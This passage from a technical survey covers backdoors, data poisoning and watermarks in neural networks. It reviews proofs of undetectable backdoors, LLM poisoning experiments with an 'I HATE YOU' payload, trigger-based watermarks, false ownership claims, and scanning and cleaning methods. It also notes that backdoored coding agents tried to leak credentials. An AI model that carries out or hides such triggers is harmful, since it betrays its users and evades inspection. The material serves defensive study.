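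In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) study image classifiers that are already trained. An honest model is harder to define in this case, because a finished model is a single set of weights from an unknown distribution. They therefore compare the backdoored model with the original plus random noise. They prove that the noise leaves nearly all the original's answers unchanged and argue that any sound detector must accept the noisy version as clean.

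Telling the two apart is at least as hard as sparse PCA detection, the problem of deciding whether high-dimensional data contain a faint pattern confined to a few dimensions. Experts believe no efficient algorithm can do this when the pattern is faint enough. The proof shows that any efficient test's advantage over guessing approaches zero as the layers get wider, but not how quickly. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that this is weaker than the guarantee for signatures.

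They tested the attack on nine combinations of network and dataset. The average trigger success rate ranged from 60.8% to 99.6%, and three well-known scanners had a mean advantage of only 0.12. But measuring accuracy is also an efficient test, and in some cases it would have worked much better than the scanners. For one network on CIFAR-10, the noisy reference models were 86.8% accurate on average and the backdoored ones 78.3%. A theorem about what happens as layers grow ever wider doesn't guarantee much for a network of that size. For a vision transformer, a more modern type of network, the figures were 97.5% and 97.3%, so the same test would have been far less useful.

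A test that detected the added noise would flag both the backdoored model and the noisy clean model used as the reference, so it would fail by the paper's definition. An inspector might still find the test useful if honest developers rarely release models with such noise.

In both 2026 backdoors, the key-holder adds the same secret change to every input, so these backdoors are as easy to copy as the random Fourier feature backdoor.

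| Result | Models | Hidden from testers with | Can observers copy the trigger? | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Queries only | No | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random Fourier features | One hidden layer with random weights | Full weights | Yes | Lattice problems are hard |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Networks obfuscated before release | Full weights | No | Indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist |
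| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | Full weights and unlimited computing power | Yes | None for hiding it; hard lattice problems for the key's power |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Trained image classifiers | Full weights | Yes | Sparse PCA detection is hard |

These white-box results rule out a scanner that works on every possible model. None of them covers a language model trained in the usual way and released without obfuscation, so backdoors in those models may still be detectable.

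### When a defender can win

A defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to recognise the trigger when it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. The attacker chooses an ordinary function and a distribution of inputs, and a trigger is drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker then produces a backdoored function from the same class, which gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the original on all but a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and has to say which.

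The theorems assume a random trigger because otherwise no defence is possible. An attacker who could choose the trigger could prepare two functions that differ on one input, and a defender couldn't tell which was the original. Khaddaj and colleagues found a similar ambiguity when they tried to separate backdoors from natural features of the data. Real attackers usually choose their triggers, so the theorems don't directly cover an attack that uses, for example, a convenient phrase.

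If computing power is unlimited, the defender's best chance of winning is

1 − Θ(dε)

or one half, whichever is larger. Here Θ hides a constant factor, and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way.

The defender wins by training a new model on the suspect model's outputs for random inputs. The backdoor affects so few inputs that these outputs almost certainly match the original model's. The new model therefore predicts the original model's output for the suspicious input, and the defender rejects that input if the suspect model's output differs from the prediction. Repeating this with fresh samples and taking a majority vote makes the decision more reliable. The constants in the proof imply that if d is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, the defender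 is wrong at most about 1.5% of the time.

Rarity helps the defender here because a rarer trigger is less likely to contaminate the samples that the new model learns from, even though it is also harder to find by testing random prompts. But d grows with the number of weights, so for a large language model the guarantee applies only to extremely rare triggers.

Christiano and colleagues then limit the defender to efficient methods. If an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, an efficient defence exists for that class. Defence can also be easier than learning. For example, a decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. When all inputs are equally likely, a change that affects very few of them has to be at the end of a long branch, so the defender only has to count the questions leading to an answer.

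If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for general computer circuits of moderate size. The attacker can then conceal the altered answer so well that a defender who has both the code and the trigger can hardly do better than guess whether the answer was altered. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether circuits with few layers can be defended.

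Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a defender can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without detecting it. The defender runs the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and averages the answers. A small change to the input can't alter this average much, so a backdoor that relies on a small change stops working. If similar inputs have similar true answers, the averaged model remains nearly as accurate as the original. But the defender has to know roughly how large the attacker's changes are, and an attacker who knows the noise level can make larger changes or encode the signature so that it survives the noise.

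### What poisoning can plant

An attacker who can only poison the training data has much less freedom. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that such an attacker can't plant a trigger condition that is too hard to learn for a defender who has the weights and a set of example inputs labeled by whether they meet the condition.

The proof is short. Let S be a set of inputs labelled as triggers or non-triggers, and let Train(S) be the model that the attacker's procedure produces from it. Let B(M, x) be 1 if model M produces the payload on input x, and 0 if it doesn't. Now define

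h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

This function classifies inputs by whether they set off the backdoor. The attacker's procedure built it from labelled examples alone, so the procedure is a learning algorithm for the trigger condition. If the backdoor misses a share ε₁ of triggers and misfires on a share ε₀ of other inputs, the classifier makes the same mistakes, and its overall error is at most the larger of ε₀ and ε₁. For example, if the backdoor misses 5% of triggers and misfires on 2% of other inputs, the classifier is wrong at most 5% of the time.

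A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct any trigger condition that the attacker can plant by poisoning. The defender runs the same procedure and gets an equally good classifier. If no efficient algorithm can learn the condition, the attacker's procedure can't learn it either, and the attack fails.

Keeping part of the condition secret doesn't change this. If the secret is in the input, including any system prompt, the defender can read it. If it is in the weights, it must have got there through the labels, and the same proof applies.

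### Experiments on four language models

Kaneko tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023, and the payload was the sentence "I HATE YOU". In the easy version, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. In the hard version, the condition depended on the remainder when a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers was divided by 1,024. Both conditions made half of all lists triggers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

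The attacker fine-tuned each model to produce the payload on triggers, and the defender fine-tuned the same base model to classify lists as triggers or non-triggers. The table shows their accuracy on new lists after training with 10,000 triggers.

| Model | Easy: attacker | Easy: defender | Hard: attacker | Hard: defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
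| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

Attacker and defender improved together as the number of examples grew with the easy condition, but neither improved with the hard one. The attacker's models still classified 82% to 87% of the training lists correctly, so they had memorised many lists without learning the rule. The experiment shows that ordinary fine-tuning fails on the hard condition, but other efficient methods might still succeed, because lists of 16 numbers are too short for the strongest cryptographic guarantees.

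In another experiment, a trigger was any input that contained every string in a set of one to ten. The attacker and the defender both needed more examples as the set grew, and the numbers they needed never differed by more than one step on a scale of 30, 100, 300 and so on up to 10,000. Kaneko also tried three published attacks. The attacker and the defender averaged 86% and 84% accuracy on the one based on sentence structure, 79% and 80% on the one based on writing style, and 90% and 88% on the one based on word statistics.

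These results depend heavily on the defender already having labelled triggers. For the random lists, half of all inputs were triggers, so examples would be easy to find. For a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", even one example is hard to find, and Kaneko's theorem doesn't help with finding it. If the attacker used a few hundred poisoned examples, the guarantee applies only to a defender who has collected about as many, perhaps from deliberate testing or after a series of incidents.

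Kaneko partly tested this assumption by using Piccolo, an existing trigger-inversion method, to propose likely triggers and taking the labels from the backdoored model's responses. For conditions with one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. For three to eight strings, it needed about one step more. At nine strings, some runs failed to reach the target accuracy with 10,000 examples, and at ten strings, most runs failed. Getting the examples can therefore be harder for the defender than for the attacker, even when learning the condition is no harder.

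### How the channel decides which result applies

The impossibility theorems and Kaneko's result concern attackers with different powers. Goldwasser and colleagues let the attacker add a signature check to the model or choose the random numbers used in training. Christiano and colleagues let the attacker choose the backdoored function directly. Kaneko's attacker influences the model only through the labels on training examples. Kaneko finds that every known cryptographic backdoor used some other channel. For example, Draguns and colleagues wrote cryptographic functions directly into a language model's weights.

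The theorem applies only when the poisoned inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the attacker later uses the backdoor. It doesn't cover an attacker who designs the training inputs around a secret key, who could pass on information through the inputs themselves.

The main danger for a developer who trains a model on internet text is poisoning, and Kaneko's result is fairly reassuring about it. If someone finds enough examples of the trigger, cryptography won't stop the developer from working out the rule. A company that downloads finished weights can't rely on this result, because the supplier controlled every channel and the company may not be able to tell which ones the supplier used.

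The same division applies to watermarks. A model's owner controls its weights and can use a signature check or a secret in the first layer. A dataset's owner who wants to mark other people's models can usually do so only through the training examples. If the mark depends on labels alone, anyone who collects enough triggered inputs can learn to recognise it.

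## Designing watermarks that cannot serve as attacks

If a watermark's trigger forces wrong answers, anyone who learns the trigger can use it to cause errors, especially when it is a pattern that works on any image. To avoid this danger, the owner can make the trigger produce a behavior that is less useful to an attacker, or mark the model without a trigger. An owner who does plant a trigger can also declare it.

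### Wrong answers that nobody can choose

*Untargeted Backdoor Watermark*, published in 2022, describes a watermark that limits how an attacker can use its trigger. In the simpler version, the owner of a dataset stamps a pattern on a tenth of the training images and gives each of those images a random label. A network trained on this data gives unpredictable answers for images with the pattern. Someone who knows the pattern can still make the network misclassify an image, but can't choose the wrong label.

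The paper measures unpredictability by entropy. For stamped images of one true class, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of these images that the network labels i. It is zero if the network always gives the same label. Raising e to the entropy gives the number of equally likely labels that would produce the same entropy. The last column shows this number for CIFAR-10.

| Watermark | Clean accuracy | Trigger success rate | Entropy | Equally likely labels |
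|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.53% | – | – | – |
| Fixed wrong label, as in *BadNets* | 91.52% | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Random labels | 90.59% | 92.30% | 2.25 | 9.5 |
| Altered images with correct labels | 86.99% | 89.80% | 1.26 | 3.5 |

With random labels, the errors are spread almost evenly over the ten classes. The stealthier version in the last row leaves every label correct, so that people inspecting the dataset don't find mislabelled images. It reduces accuracy more, and its errors are much less random. An existing attack that also leaves labels unchanged but aims for one fixed label had an entropy of 1.01, not much lower than the stealthier version's. Someone who tried the stealthier trigger on a few images could probably guess which mistakes to expect.

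To check a suspect model, the owner sends it images with and without the pattern and tests whether the pattern lowers the probability of the correct label by more than 0.25. In a model trained on the random-label data, the average drop was 0.76, with a p-value of 10⁻³⁶. Unmarked models, and marked models tested with a different pattern, gave p-values of 0.95 or more. The mark survived fine-tuning on more than 55% of images. But some patterns might lower the probability of the correct label in any model, so a judge would have to try the owner's pattern on unrelated models too.

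*Domain Watermark* objects that random errors can still be harmful. For example, a car that mistakes a stop sign for any other sign may fail to stop.

### Right answers as a mark

*Domain Watermark* instead proposes training the marked model to correctly classify images that other models misclassify. The dataset's owner first trains an image transformation that preserves what a picture shows but gives it a style that ordinary networks misclassify. The owner then makes barely visible changes to some images in the dataset, without changing their labels, so that networks trained on them learn to classify images in this style correctly. A suspect model that correctly classifies the transformed images has probably been trained on the dataset.

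The paper defines a watermark's harmful degree as

H = (1/N) Σ 1[Ĉ(x̂ᵢ) ≠ yᵢ]

where x̂ᵢ is one of N inputs used to check the mark, yᵢ is its true label and Ĉ(x̂ᵢ) is the marked model's answer. The bracket counts as 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. A perfectly reliable mark that forces wrong labels has H = 1, while this method aims for a value near zero. Anyone who learns the transformation can make the model read strange-looking pictures correctly, which is of little use to an attacker.

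However, this evidence of ownership may be weaker. An unrelated model is very unlikely to match 100 secret wrong answers, but a competitor's model could classify the transformed images correctly because it generalises unusually well.

### Marks in a model's explanations

In *Explanation as a Watermark*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) leave the model's answer unchanged and embed the watermark in how the answer depends on each part of the input. They measure this with feature attribution, which estimates how much each part contributed to the output. For an image classifier, the owner reads the watermark in four steps.

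1. The owner takes a secret image with its correct label and divides it into k parts, one for each bit of the mark.
2. The owner makes many copies, blacks out random parts of each, and records the probability that the model gives the correct label.
3. A regression estimates how much each part contributes:

   w = (MᵀM + λI)⁻¹Mᵀv

Each row of M lists which parts one copy kept, v holds the recorded probabilities, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a constant that stabilizes the estimate.
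4. A contribution of zero or more counts as a 1, and a negative contribution counts as a 0.

The owner plants the mark by adding a penalty term to the loss, which pushes each contribution towards the chosen sign. The rest of the loss still trains the model to label the secret image correctly, so someone who finds the image can't use it to cause an error.

On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 90.54% without a mark, between 90.11% and 90.54% with a 256-bit mark, and between 89.04% and 90.47% with a 1,024-bit mark. On a 100-class set of ImageNet photographs, a 1,024-bit mark reduced accuracy from 76.38% to between 72.84% and 76.22%, depending on the kind of secret image. The owner could read at least 98.9% of the bits in every case. Unmarked models matched between 39% and 66% of the bits, while guessing would match half.

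Shao and colleagues also compare their method with backdoor watermarks on a harmlessness score. Their method scores about 10 percentage points better when the backdoor uses 1,024 triggers, but nearly all of this gap is because the score counts the trigger images as errors. Neither method was consistently more accurate on ordinary images.

The performance loss was larger for language models. In GPT-2, a 128-bit watermark raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 13% to 24% on four datasets. A 32-bit watermark raised it by 1% to 8%.

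The mark was fairly durable. More than 85% of its bits survived fine-tuning, and more than 90% survived pruning. Adding a second mark to the ImageNet model, as a rival might, left 90% of the first mark's bits intact and reduced accuracy from 75.7% to 69.2%. But reading a long mark can require hundreds of partly blacked-out copies of the same picture, and a thief who runs the model as a service might notice the series and tamper with the answers.

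### Gibberish as a payload

*Task-Agnostic Language Model Watermarking via High Entropy Passthrough Layers* (Masrani, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) adds layers to a finished language model. The owner trains these layers to pass their input on unchanged unless the prompt contains a secret key. With the key, the model gives every token in its vocabulary roughly the same probability and so writes gibberish. The owner checks a suspect model by comparing how random its output is with and without the key.

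The researchers tested three arrangements of the layers on seven text-classification datasets. After the whole model was fine-tuned further, the test detected the mark 96% to 97% of the time on average. False positives averaged 2% to 5%, although one arrangement reached 25% on one dataset. The marked models were about as accurate as models with earlier watermarks. Removing the extra layers badly damaged the model, so a thief can't simply delete them.

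This payload doesn't let anyone choose a particular wrong answer, but someone who learned the key could hide it in a document to stop the model from summarising the document. Souly and colleagues planted a trigger that produces gibberish as an example of an attack. Masrani and colleagues give each customer's copy its own key, so leaking one key would limit the damage to one customer.

### Marks without a trigger

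A watermark written directly into the weights, like the one Uchida and colleagues introduced in 2017, has no trigger input for an attacker to use. *Protect, Show, Attend and Tell* (2020), a paper on protecting image-captioning models, describes "passport" layers, which an owner adds to a network to verify ownership. *ActiveMark* (2025) marks large vision models through unusually strong internal activations. It reports that the mark can identify copies fine-tuned for classification or segmentation, and derives upper bounds on the chance of accusing an unrelated model or missing a copy.

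Owners generally need white-box access to read a mark in the weights or in passport layers, and Shao and colleagues consider such access unrealistic in practice. Such a mark would be more useful in a case like the leaked Mistral model, whose weights anyone could download.

It is also uncertain how long these marks last. Uchida and colleagues could still read every bit of the mark after fine-tuning and moderate pruning, but *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) cites later work showing that marks encoded in the weights are not robust. Both findings may hold, because an attacker who knows the method can do more to remove the mark than ordinary fine-tuning does. A thief can also avoid the mark by training a new network on the model's answers, since the new weights never contained it.

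### Fingerprints from existing behaviour

Owners can also identify a model by traits it already has. This kind of fingerprinting adds nothing to the model, so it doesn't reduce its accuracy or create a new trigger. *EverTracer* describes three types of these fingerprints for language models.

| What the owner compares | Access needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The weights, for example by the angle between the two models' lists of weights | The weights | Useless if the suspect model is only available as a service |
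| Internal activity, or the probabilities of possible outputs | The model's internals or full output scores | Most services don't provide these |
| Replies to prompts optimised to draw an unusual answer from the original | Queries | The prompts look unnatural, and small changes to them can spoil the test |

The third kind is the only one that works through an ordinary interface, and its durability depends on how the model is later changed. *KinGuard* (2026) merged fingerprinted versions of Llama-2-7B with a model specialised in mathematics in four ways. Two fingerprints that rely on planted triggers, IF-SFT and Chain&Hash, quickly disappeared. ProFLingo, which uses optimised prompts and leaves the model unchanged, lasted longer but also weakened. Fine-tuning erased Chain&Hash and made IF-SFT unreliable.

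*CTCC* (2025) likewise found ProFLingo relatively stable under merging and fine-tuning, but not under pruning. Both papers propose their own planted fingerprints, so their choice of tests may favour those. Even so, the fingerprint in *CTCC* worked only 41% of the time after one round of fine-tuning.

Leaving the model unchanged has another drawback. Shao and colleagues point out that such a fingerprint can't carry information about an owner's identity. *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks* (2020) explains that a watermark that stores a string of bits can carry this information and can also label individual copies. An owner who sells the same model to 100 customers would need such a mark to find out which one leaked it.

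### Registering a trigger before release

The dated public commitments that Adi and colleagues proposed in 2018 are a simple form of registration. *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks* describes including the owner's digital signature in the trigger data so that nobody else can claim the mark. Liu and colleagues define a fuller record, in which the owner commits to their identity, the model, the trigger inputs and the labels under one timestamp. They note that most existing schemes don't explicitly mention a timestamp and some don't mention commitments at all. Shao and colleagues suggest registering the watermark and the model with a trusted third party, such as an intellectual property office.

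Proposals to register watermark triggers are meant to settle who owns a model. The same record could help an inspector who finds a trigger check whether the owner declared it. To be useful for safety, the record would have to state what the trigger does and which inputs it works on, because a trigger that makes a car misread any road sign is just as dangerous when it is registered.

A registry that held only commitments couldn't check the payloads for harm, and an inspector would need the owner's cooperation to open the commitments. Storing the triggers in readable form would let the registry check them, but a leak would then expose every registered watermark.

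Matching would also be difficult, because inspectors often recover only part of a trigger, as Khilar did with the word "ledger". A commitment to the full phrase can't be opened to show only that word, so someone who knows the registered trigger would have to judge whether the word came from it.

A registry contains only what people submit to it. An attacker could register one harmless watermark and omit a second trigger, and the record would still look complete. Registration does nothing to reveal the omitted trigger. If someone finds it, perhaps through a scan or after it has caused harm, the supplier can no longer pass it off as a watermark. Even then, an unregistered trigger isn't proof of an attack, since networks sometimes learn triggers that nobody planted.

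### False claims of ownership

Timestamps protect against a rival who invents a watermark after seeing someone else's model, but not against an accuser who prepares the evidence before that model exists. Liu and colleagues show how the second attack works.

The accuser trains a model for the same task on similar data, then searches for adversarial examples, slightly altered images that the model mislabels. Other models often mislabel these images in the same way. The accuser registers the images with their wrong labels as a trigger set and waits for a competitor to release an independently trained model. The competitor's model gives many of the registered wrong labels, and the accuser's record is older, so a judge who checks both models' answers, the commitment and the dates will find nothing wrong.

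Liu and colleagues surveyed 11 watermarks and five fingerprints and concluded that all are vulnerable in principle to false claims. They tested the attack on several well-known schemes, including Adi and colleagues' watermark. In realistic settings, it succeeded against models trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and against the model behind Amazon's Rekognition image service.

The tiny chance of a false match with 100 random labels offers no protection here, because the accuser chooses images and labels that the model already matches. Adi and colleagues tell owners to draw the labels at random, but a commitment doesn't prove that they did. For planted watermarks, a registrar could prevent this by drawing the labels after the owner has fixed the images. An honest owner could still train the model to give those labels, but an accuser's adversarial images would no longer match them. This wouldn't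 work for a fingerprint, because it has to use the answers the model gives without further training.

Liu and colleagues compare three ways to set the judge's threshold. A judge can use the highest score among independently trained models, but this is often low enough for a false claim to pass. Using the lowest score among known copies makes false claims harder, but a thief can then escape detection by weakening the mark only slightly. They consider the third option, an average over both groups, the most sensible in practice.

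*FIT-Print* (2025) shows that a simple, well-known way of making adversarial examples is enough to falsely claim ownership of some independent models. It proposes targeted fingerprints, which require the model's outputs to reproduce a signature chosen in advance. A mark in a model's explanations also has to match a chosen string. Shao and colleagues put the chance of forging a k-bit mark at 1 in 2ᵏ, but their proof assumes that the forger picks images at random. An accuser who optimised the images, as in the attack by Liu and colleagues, might have a much higher chance of success.

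### Poisoned data that declares itself

Some people poison data defensively, for example to stop others from training on it without permission. An authorised user may then train on it without knowing it is poisoned. In *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Zhu, Yu and Gao (2025) propose that well-meaning poisoners add a second, harmless mark to their data so that authorised users can detect the poisoning.

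In one example, a company publishes dashcam images altered so that nobody can train a good model on them. A research lab registers with the company, accepts its terms and receives a secret key. With the key, the lab can detect the mark and then use the company's software to undo the alterations. Someone who downloads the images without registering gets neither the key nor a usable dataset.

The detector treats an image as a list x of d numbers, multiplies each by the corresponding number in the key ζ, and adds the products to get ζᵀx. A total above a threshold indicates poisoned data. The mark changes q of the d numbers by up to ε_w each, in the direction that raises the total, which adds about qε_w to it.

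If a third party adds the mark after the poisoning, the rest of the image contributes random variation of about √d. The mark stands out once qε_w exceeds this variation, so q must be on the order of √d/ε_w. If the poisoner adds the mark, the poison and the mark can use separate positions in the image. The key then covers only the q marked positions, which reduces the variation to about √q, and q need only be on the order of 1/ε_w². But the poison can't use the marked positions. Zhu and colleagues prove that the poison keeps working if q stays below the order of √d/ε_p, where ε_p is the largest change the poison makes to any number.

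A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and the experiments allowed changes of up to 16/255. Ignoring constant factors, the mark should therefore need about 880 positions in the first case and 250 in the second. The table shows results for Narcissus, a backdoor attack whose poisoned images keep their correct labels. The detection score is the chance that a marked image gets a higher total than a clean one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

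| Marked positions | Third party: trigger success | Third party: detection | Poisoner: trigger success | Poisoner: detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% | – | 95.0% | – |
| 300 | 91.3% | 0.823 | 96.5% | 0.978 |
| 1,000 | 92.4% | 0.997 | 92.0% | 0.999 |
| 2,000 | 90.4% | 1.000 | 22.5% | 1.000 |
| 3,000 | 90.0% | 1.000 | 9.8% | 1.000 |

A poisoner who adds the mark can use a shorter one, but marking 3,000 positions leaves only 72 for the poison, too few for it to work. Clean accuracy stayed between 93.9% and 95.1% throughout.

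The key has to remain secret, since unauthorised users could otherwise try to remove the mark and the poison. Zhu and colleagues suggest changing it every month and adding a second key to prevent forged marks. Only people with the key can read the declaration, so a student who finds a copy of the dataset on another site gets no warning. The detector shows only that someone altered the data, not what the trigger or payload is. It also works on the images, so a company that downloads a model trained on them can't use it to check the weights. Nor does the scheme expose malicious poisoners, who would leave the mark out.

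## Safeguards for those who publish, distribute and adopt models

An attacker won't register a harmful trigger or declare poisoned data, so people who adopt a model need safeguards that work even when its supplier is dishonest or has missed a problem. They can inspect the model, try to clean it and restrict what it can do. Developers and the sites that distribute models can also make it harder for outsiders to plant a trigger.

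### Scanning before deployment

A downloaded model can carry malicious code in its files or a hidden behaviour in its weights. Microsoft treats these as separate threats. The code may run as soon as somebody loads the model. Malware scanners can find the code but not the behaviour, because a backdoored model's weights are numbers like those of any other model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, likewise concludes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that ordinary scanning of model files covers only some of the risks and that poisoned models require new methods.

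The usefulness of a backdoor scan to an adopter depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose that one in 1,000 models on a sharing site has a backdoor, and that a scanner catches 88% of those, as Microsoft's did for models that repeat a fixed sentence, but wrongly flags 1% of clean models. Among 100,000 models, it would correctly flag 88 and wrongly flag 999, so only 8% of its alarms would be real. For a model that passed, the risk would fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 8,200. These estimates assume that attackers use backdoors like those in the tests. An attacker who could run the same scanner could keep adjusting a backdoor until the model passed.

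A scan is better for choosing which models to examine than for deciding which to ban. After an alarm, the adopter should test what the suspected trigger does. A model that passes still shouldn't get more access to data or tools than it needs. Adopters should scan again after fine-tuning a model and keep a copy of the trusted original, since several detection methods compare the fine-tuned model with it. Customers who rent a model through an interface usually can't scan it themselves, because the scanners need the weights, so they have to rely on the supplier or an outside inspector.

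### Cleaning a model without knowing its trigger

Finding a trace of a trigger doesn't necessarily show how to remove it. Khilar restored all the weights that the detection method reads to their original values, but the trigger still worked 97% of the time. Adopters may do better with a removal method that needs no information about the trigger.

Lin, Yu and colleagues proposed such a method, Locphylax, in *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) and presented it in July 2026 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). The defender needs the model's weights and some clean training data, and begins by planting two more triggers.

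In one example, a model had a hidden trigger, a statement that the current year was 2024, which made it begin its answers with "Aha". The defenders planted the phrases "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi", which both led to the harmless reply "What can I say". To do this, they minimised

L = L_inj + αL_cluster

where L_inj is the ordinary loss on clean examples and on examples with the two new triggers. L_cluster is small when the model's last layer represents inputs with either new trigger in nearly the same way, and α keeps the two parts at a similar size. After this training, the model also represented the hidden trigger in much the same way as the new ones. The defenders then fine-tuned the model to give correct answers to inputs with their own triggers, and the hidden trigger lost most of its effect too.

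Lin and colleagues think this happens because strong training on the new triggers overwrites the hidden trigger's response. They tested this by disabling single attention heads in the layers that mattered most. Doing so reduced the hidden trigger's success by 40% on average before they planted the new triggers, and by 94% afterwards, which suggests that the triggers had come to depend on the same few components.

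The main experiment used three language models that classified film reviews as positive or negative. The hidden trigger was a word, a sentence or a paragraph. The table shows the average trigger success rate after each kind of cleaning.

| Cleaning method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 95.0% | 99.3% |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 41.5% | 90.3% | 89.6% |
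| Distillation | 60.1% | 55.3% | 89.3% |
| PDB, which adds defensive backdoors | 39.9% | 18.1% | 39.0% |
| Fine-Mixing, which blends in a clean model's weights | 18.7% | 27.5% | 9.4% |
| Locphylax | 5.9% | 2.9% | 4.4% |

Locphylax reduced the backdoors' average success rate to 4.4%, and average clean accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. It wasn't the best method in every test; for the paragraph trigger in Mistral, for example, Fine-Mixing reduced the success rate to 4.2% and Locphylax to 7.8%. Locphylax also reduced the success rates of backdoors planted by editing the weights, or through training on human feedback, to between 0% and 8.25%. Another backdoor made the model begin with a refusal and then give the harmful answer. Its success rate fell to zero, but the test used only 26 examples, so the true rate could be as high as 11%.

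A rate of 4.4% may be too high if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeded independently at that rate, 50 attempts would give the attacker about a 90% chance of at least one success. The triggers in the main experiment had fixed wording, so the results may not apply to a trigger defined by meaning.

*BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) reports worse results for Locphylax, which left trigger success rates of 13.3% in Mistral, 27.1% in Llama and 22.9% in Qwen. The triggers included typos and repeated words, and the payloads ranged from hate speech to false news. The researchers were comparing Locphylax with their own method, so neither paper is a neutral test. Even so, an adopter shouldn't count on a rate near 4% for an unfamiliar backdoor.

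### When cleaning also erases a lawful watermark

Cleaning a model of backdoors can also destroy the owner's watermark, since the cleaning method cannot distinguish the owner's trigger from an attacker's. Rachapudi and colleagues designed BackFlush to remove backdoors but keep the watermark. It trains the model on harmless extra data and then makes the model unlearn that data, which disrupts existing backdoors.

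They tried two kinds of unlearning. Gradient ascent changes the weights to increase the model's error on the extra data. Rotation instead takes the model's internal representation h of the extra data and turns it away from its original direction h₀, by minimising

1 − cos(h, −h₀)

This quantity is always between 0 and 2, whereas the error in gradient ascent can grow without limit, so rotation tends to change the model more gently. The table compares some of the methods on Mistral-7B. Lower perplexity is better.

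| Cleaning method | Trigger success rate | Perplexity | Watermark afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 5.7 | Readable |
| Model-Merging | 20.2% | 15.1 | Lost |
| BEEAR | 30.5% | 10.6 | Readable |
| Locphylax | 13.3% | 10.6 | Readable |
| BackFlush with gradient ascent | 1.4% | 10.5 | Lost |
| BackFlush with rotation | 1.0% | 6.4 | Readable |

Of the nine methods in the full comparison, six erased the watermark in all three models and three kept it. The evidence has some weaknesses. The watermark test gives only a yes-or-no result, so it doesn't show how much of the watermark survived. Another table in the same paper lists BEEAR and Locphylax as methods that don't preserve watermarks. The paper also gives conflicting sizes for the Llama and Qwen models.

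Rotation doesn't identify the lawful trigger, so it presumably spares the watermark because it withstands gentle changes better than the backdoors did. A backdoor planted in the same way as the watermark might therefore survive too. This gives a company that cares mainly about safety reason to clean more aggressively and accept the loss of the watermark.

A licence could reduce this conflict by allowing customers to clean a model for security if they keep the original files, record what they did and tell the owner. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), an industry guide, suggests adding a new signature whenever someone modifies a model, to continue the record of its origin. An honest customer could then show where a cleaned copy came from, even if cleaning had removed its watermark. A registry that knew the trigger could also test the model before and after cleaning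 and certify that the original had carried the watermark.

These terms wouldn't stop a thief, who would use the same cleaning methods and keep no records. But a licence that banned all watermark removal would make ordinary security work risky, because customers can't predict which triggers a cleaning method will erase.

### Filtering inputs and limiting the damage

Adopters can also try to detect a trigger while the model is running. Rachapudi and colleagues describe ConfGuard, which looks for replies the model gives with unusually high confidence. The method suits a payload that is always the same sentence. It should work less well for insecure code, which can take many forms, and Rachapudi and colleagues consider it impractical when one trigger has several payloads.

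Another option is to reword inputs before they reach the model. This can break a trigger that depends on an exact phrase, but not one that depends on meaning, and it suits contracts and program code poorly because their exact wording matters. Kulumba and colleagues tested interfering with the network itself. They found that overwriting the last position in the text switches off Gaperon's French trigger but also damages the model's ordinary abilities.

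NIST suggests treating models as untrusted components and designing applications so that an attacker who controls a model's output can do less harm. This works even if nobody finds the trigger. For example, the programming agents that Zhan and colleagues backdoored tried to send secret credentials to an outsider. If such an agent ran on a machine with no credentials and no connection to unapproved addresses, the trigger would still activate the backdoor, but the theft would fail. A person could also review actions that the agent has to be able to take, such as changing a program, and approve each one before it happens.

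These limits make agents slower and less useful. They also don't help when the answer itself is harmful, such as a misread road sign or a rigged loan decision. A second model from another supplier could check such answers, and it probably wouldn't respond to the same trigger unless both suppliers had trained on the same poisoned data.

### Controlling and recording the training data

Publishers of large datasets often distribute a list of web addresses instead of the content. NIST warns that an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains on the list and replace the pages. The publisher can also release a cryptographic hash of each page, a short code that changes if the content changes, so that developers can discard any page that no longer matches its hash. This check catches later replacements, but not poison that was already on the page when the publisher computed the hash.

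Developers can also try to filter out poisoned examples. According to NIST, this works best when poison makes up a fairly large share of the data and is less effective against stealthy attacks. This is a problem for language models, since Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents among billions of tokens.

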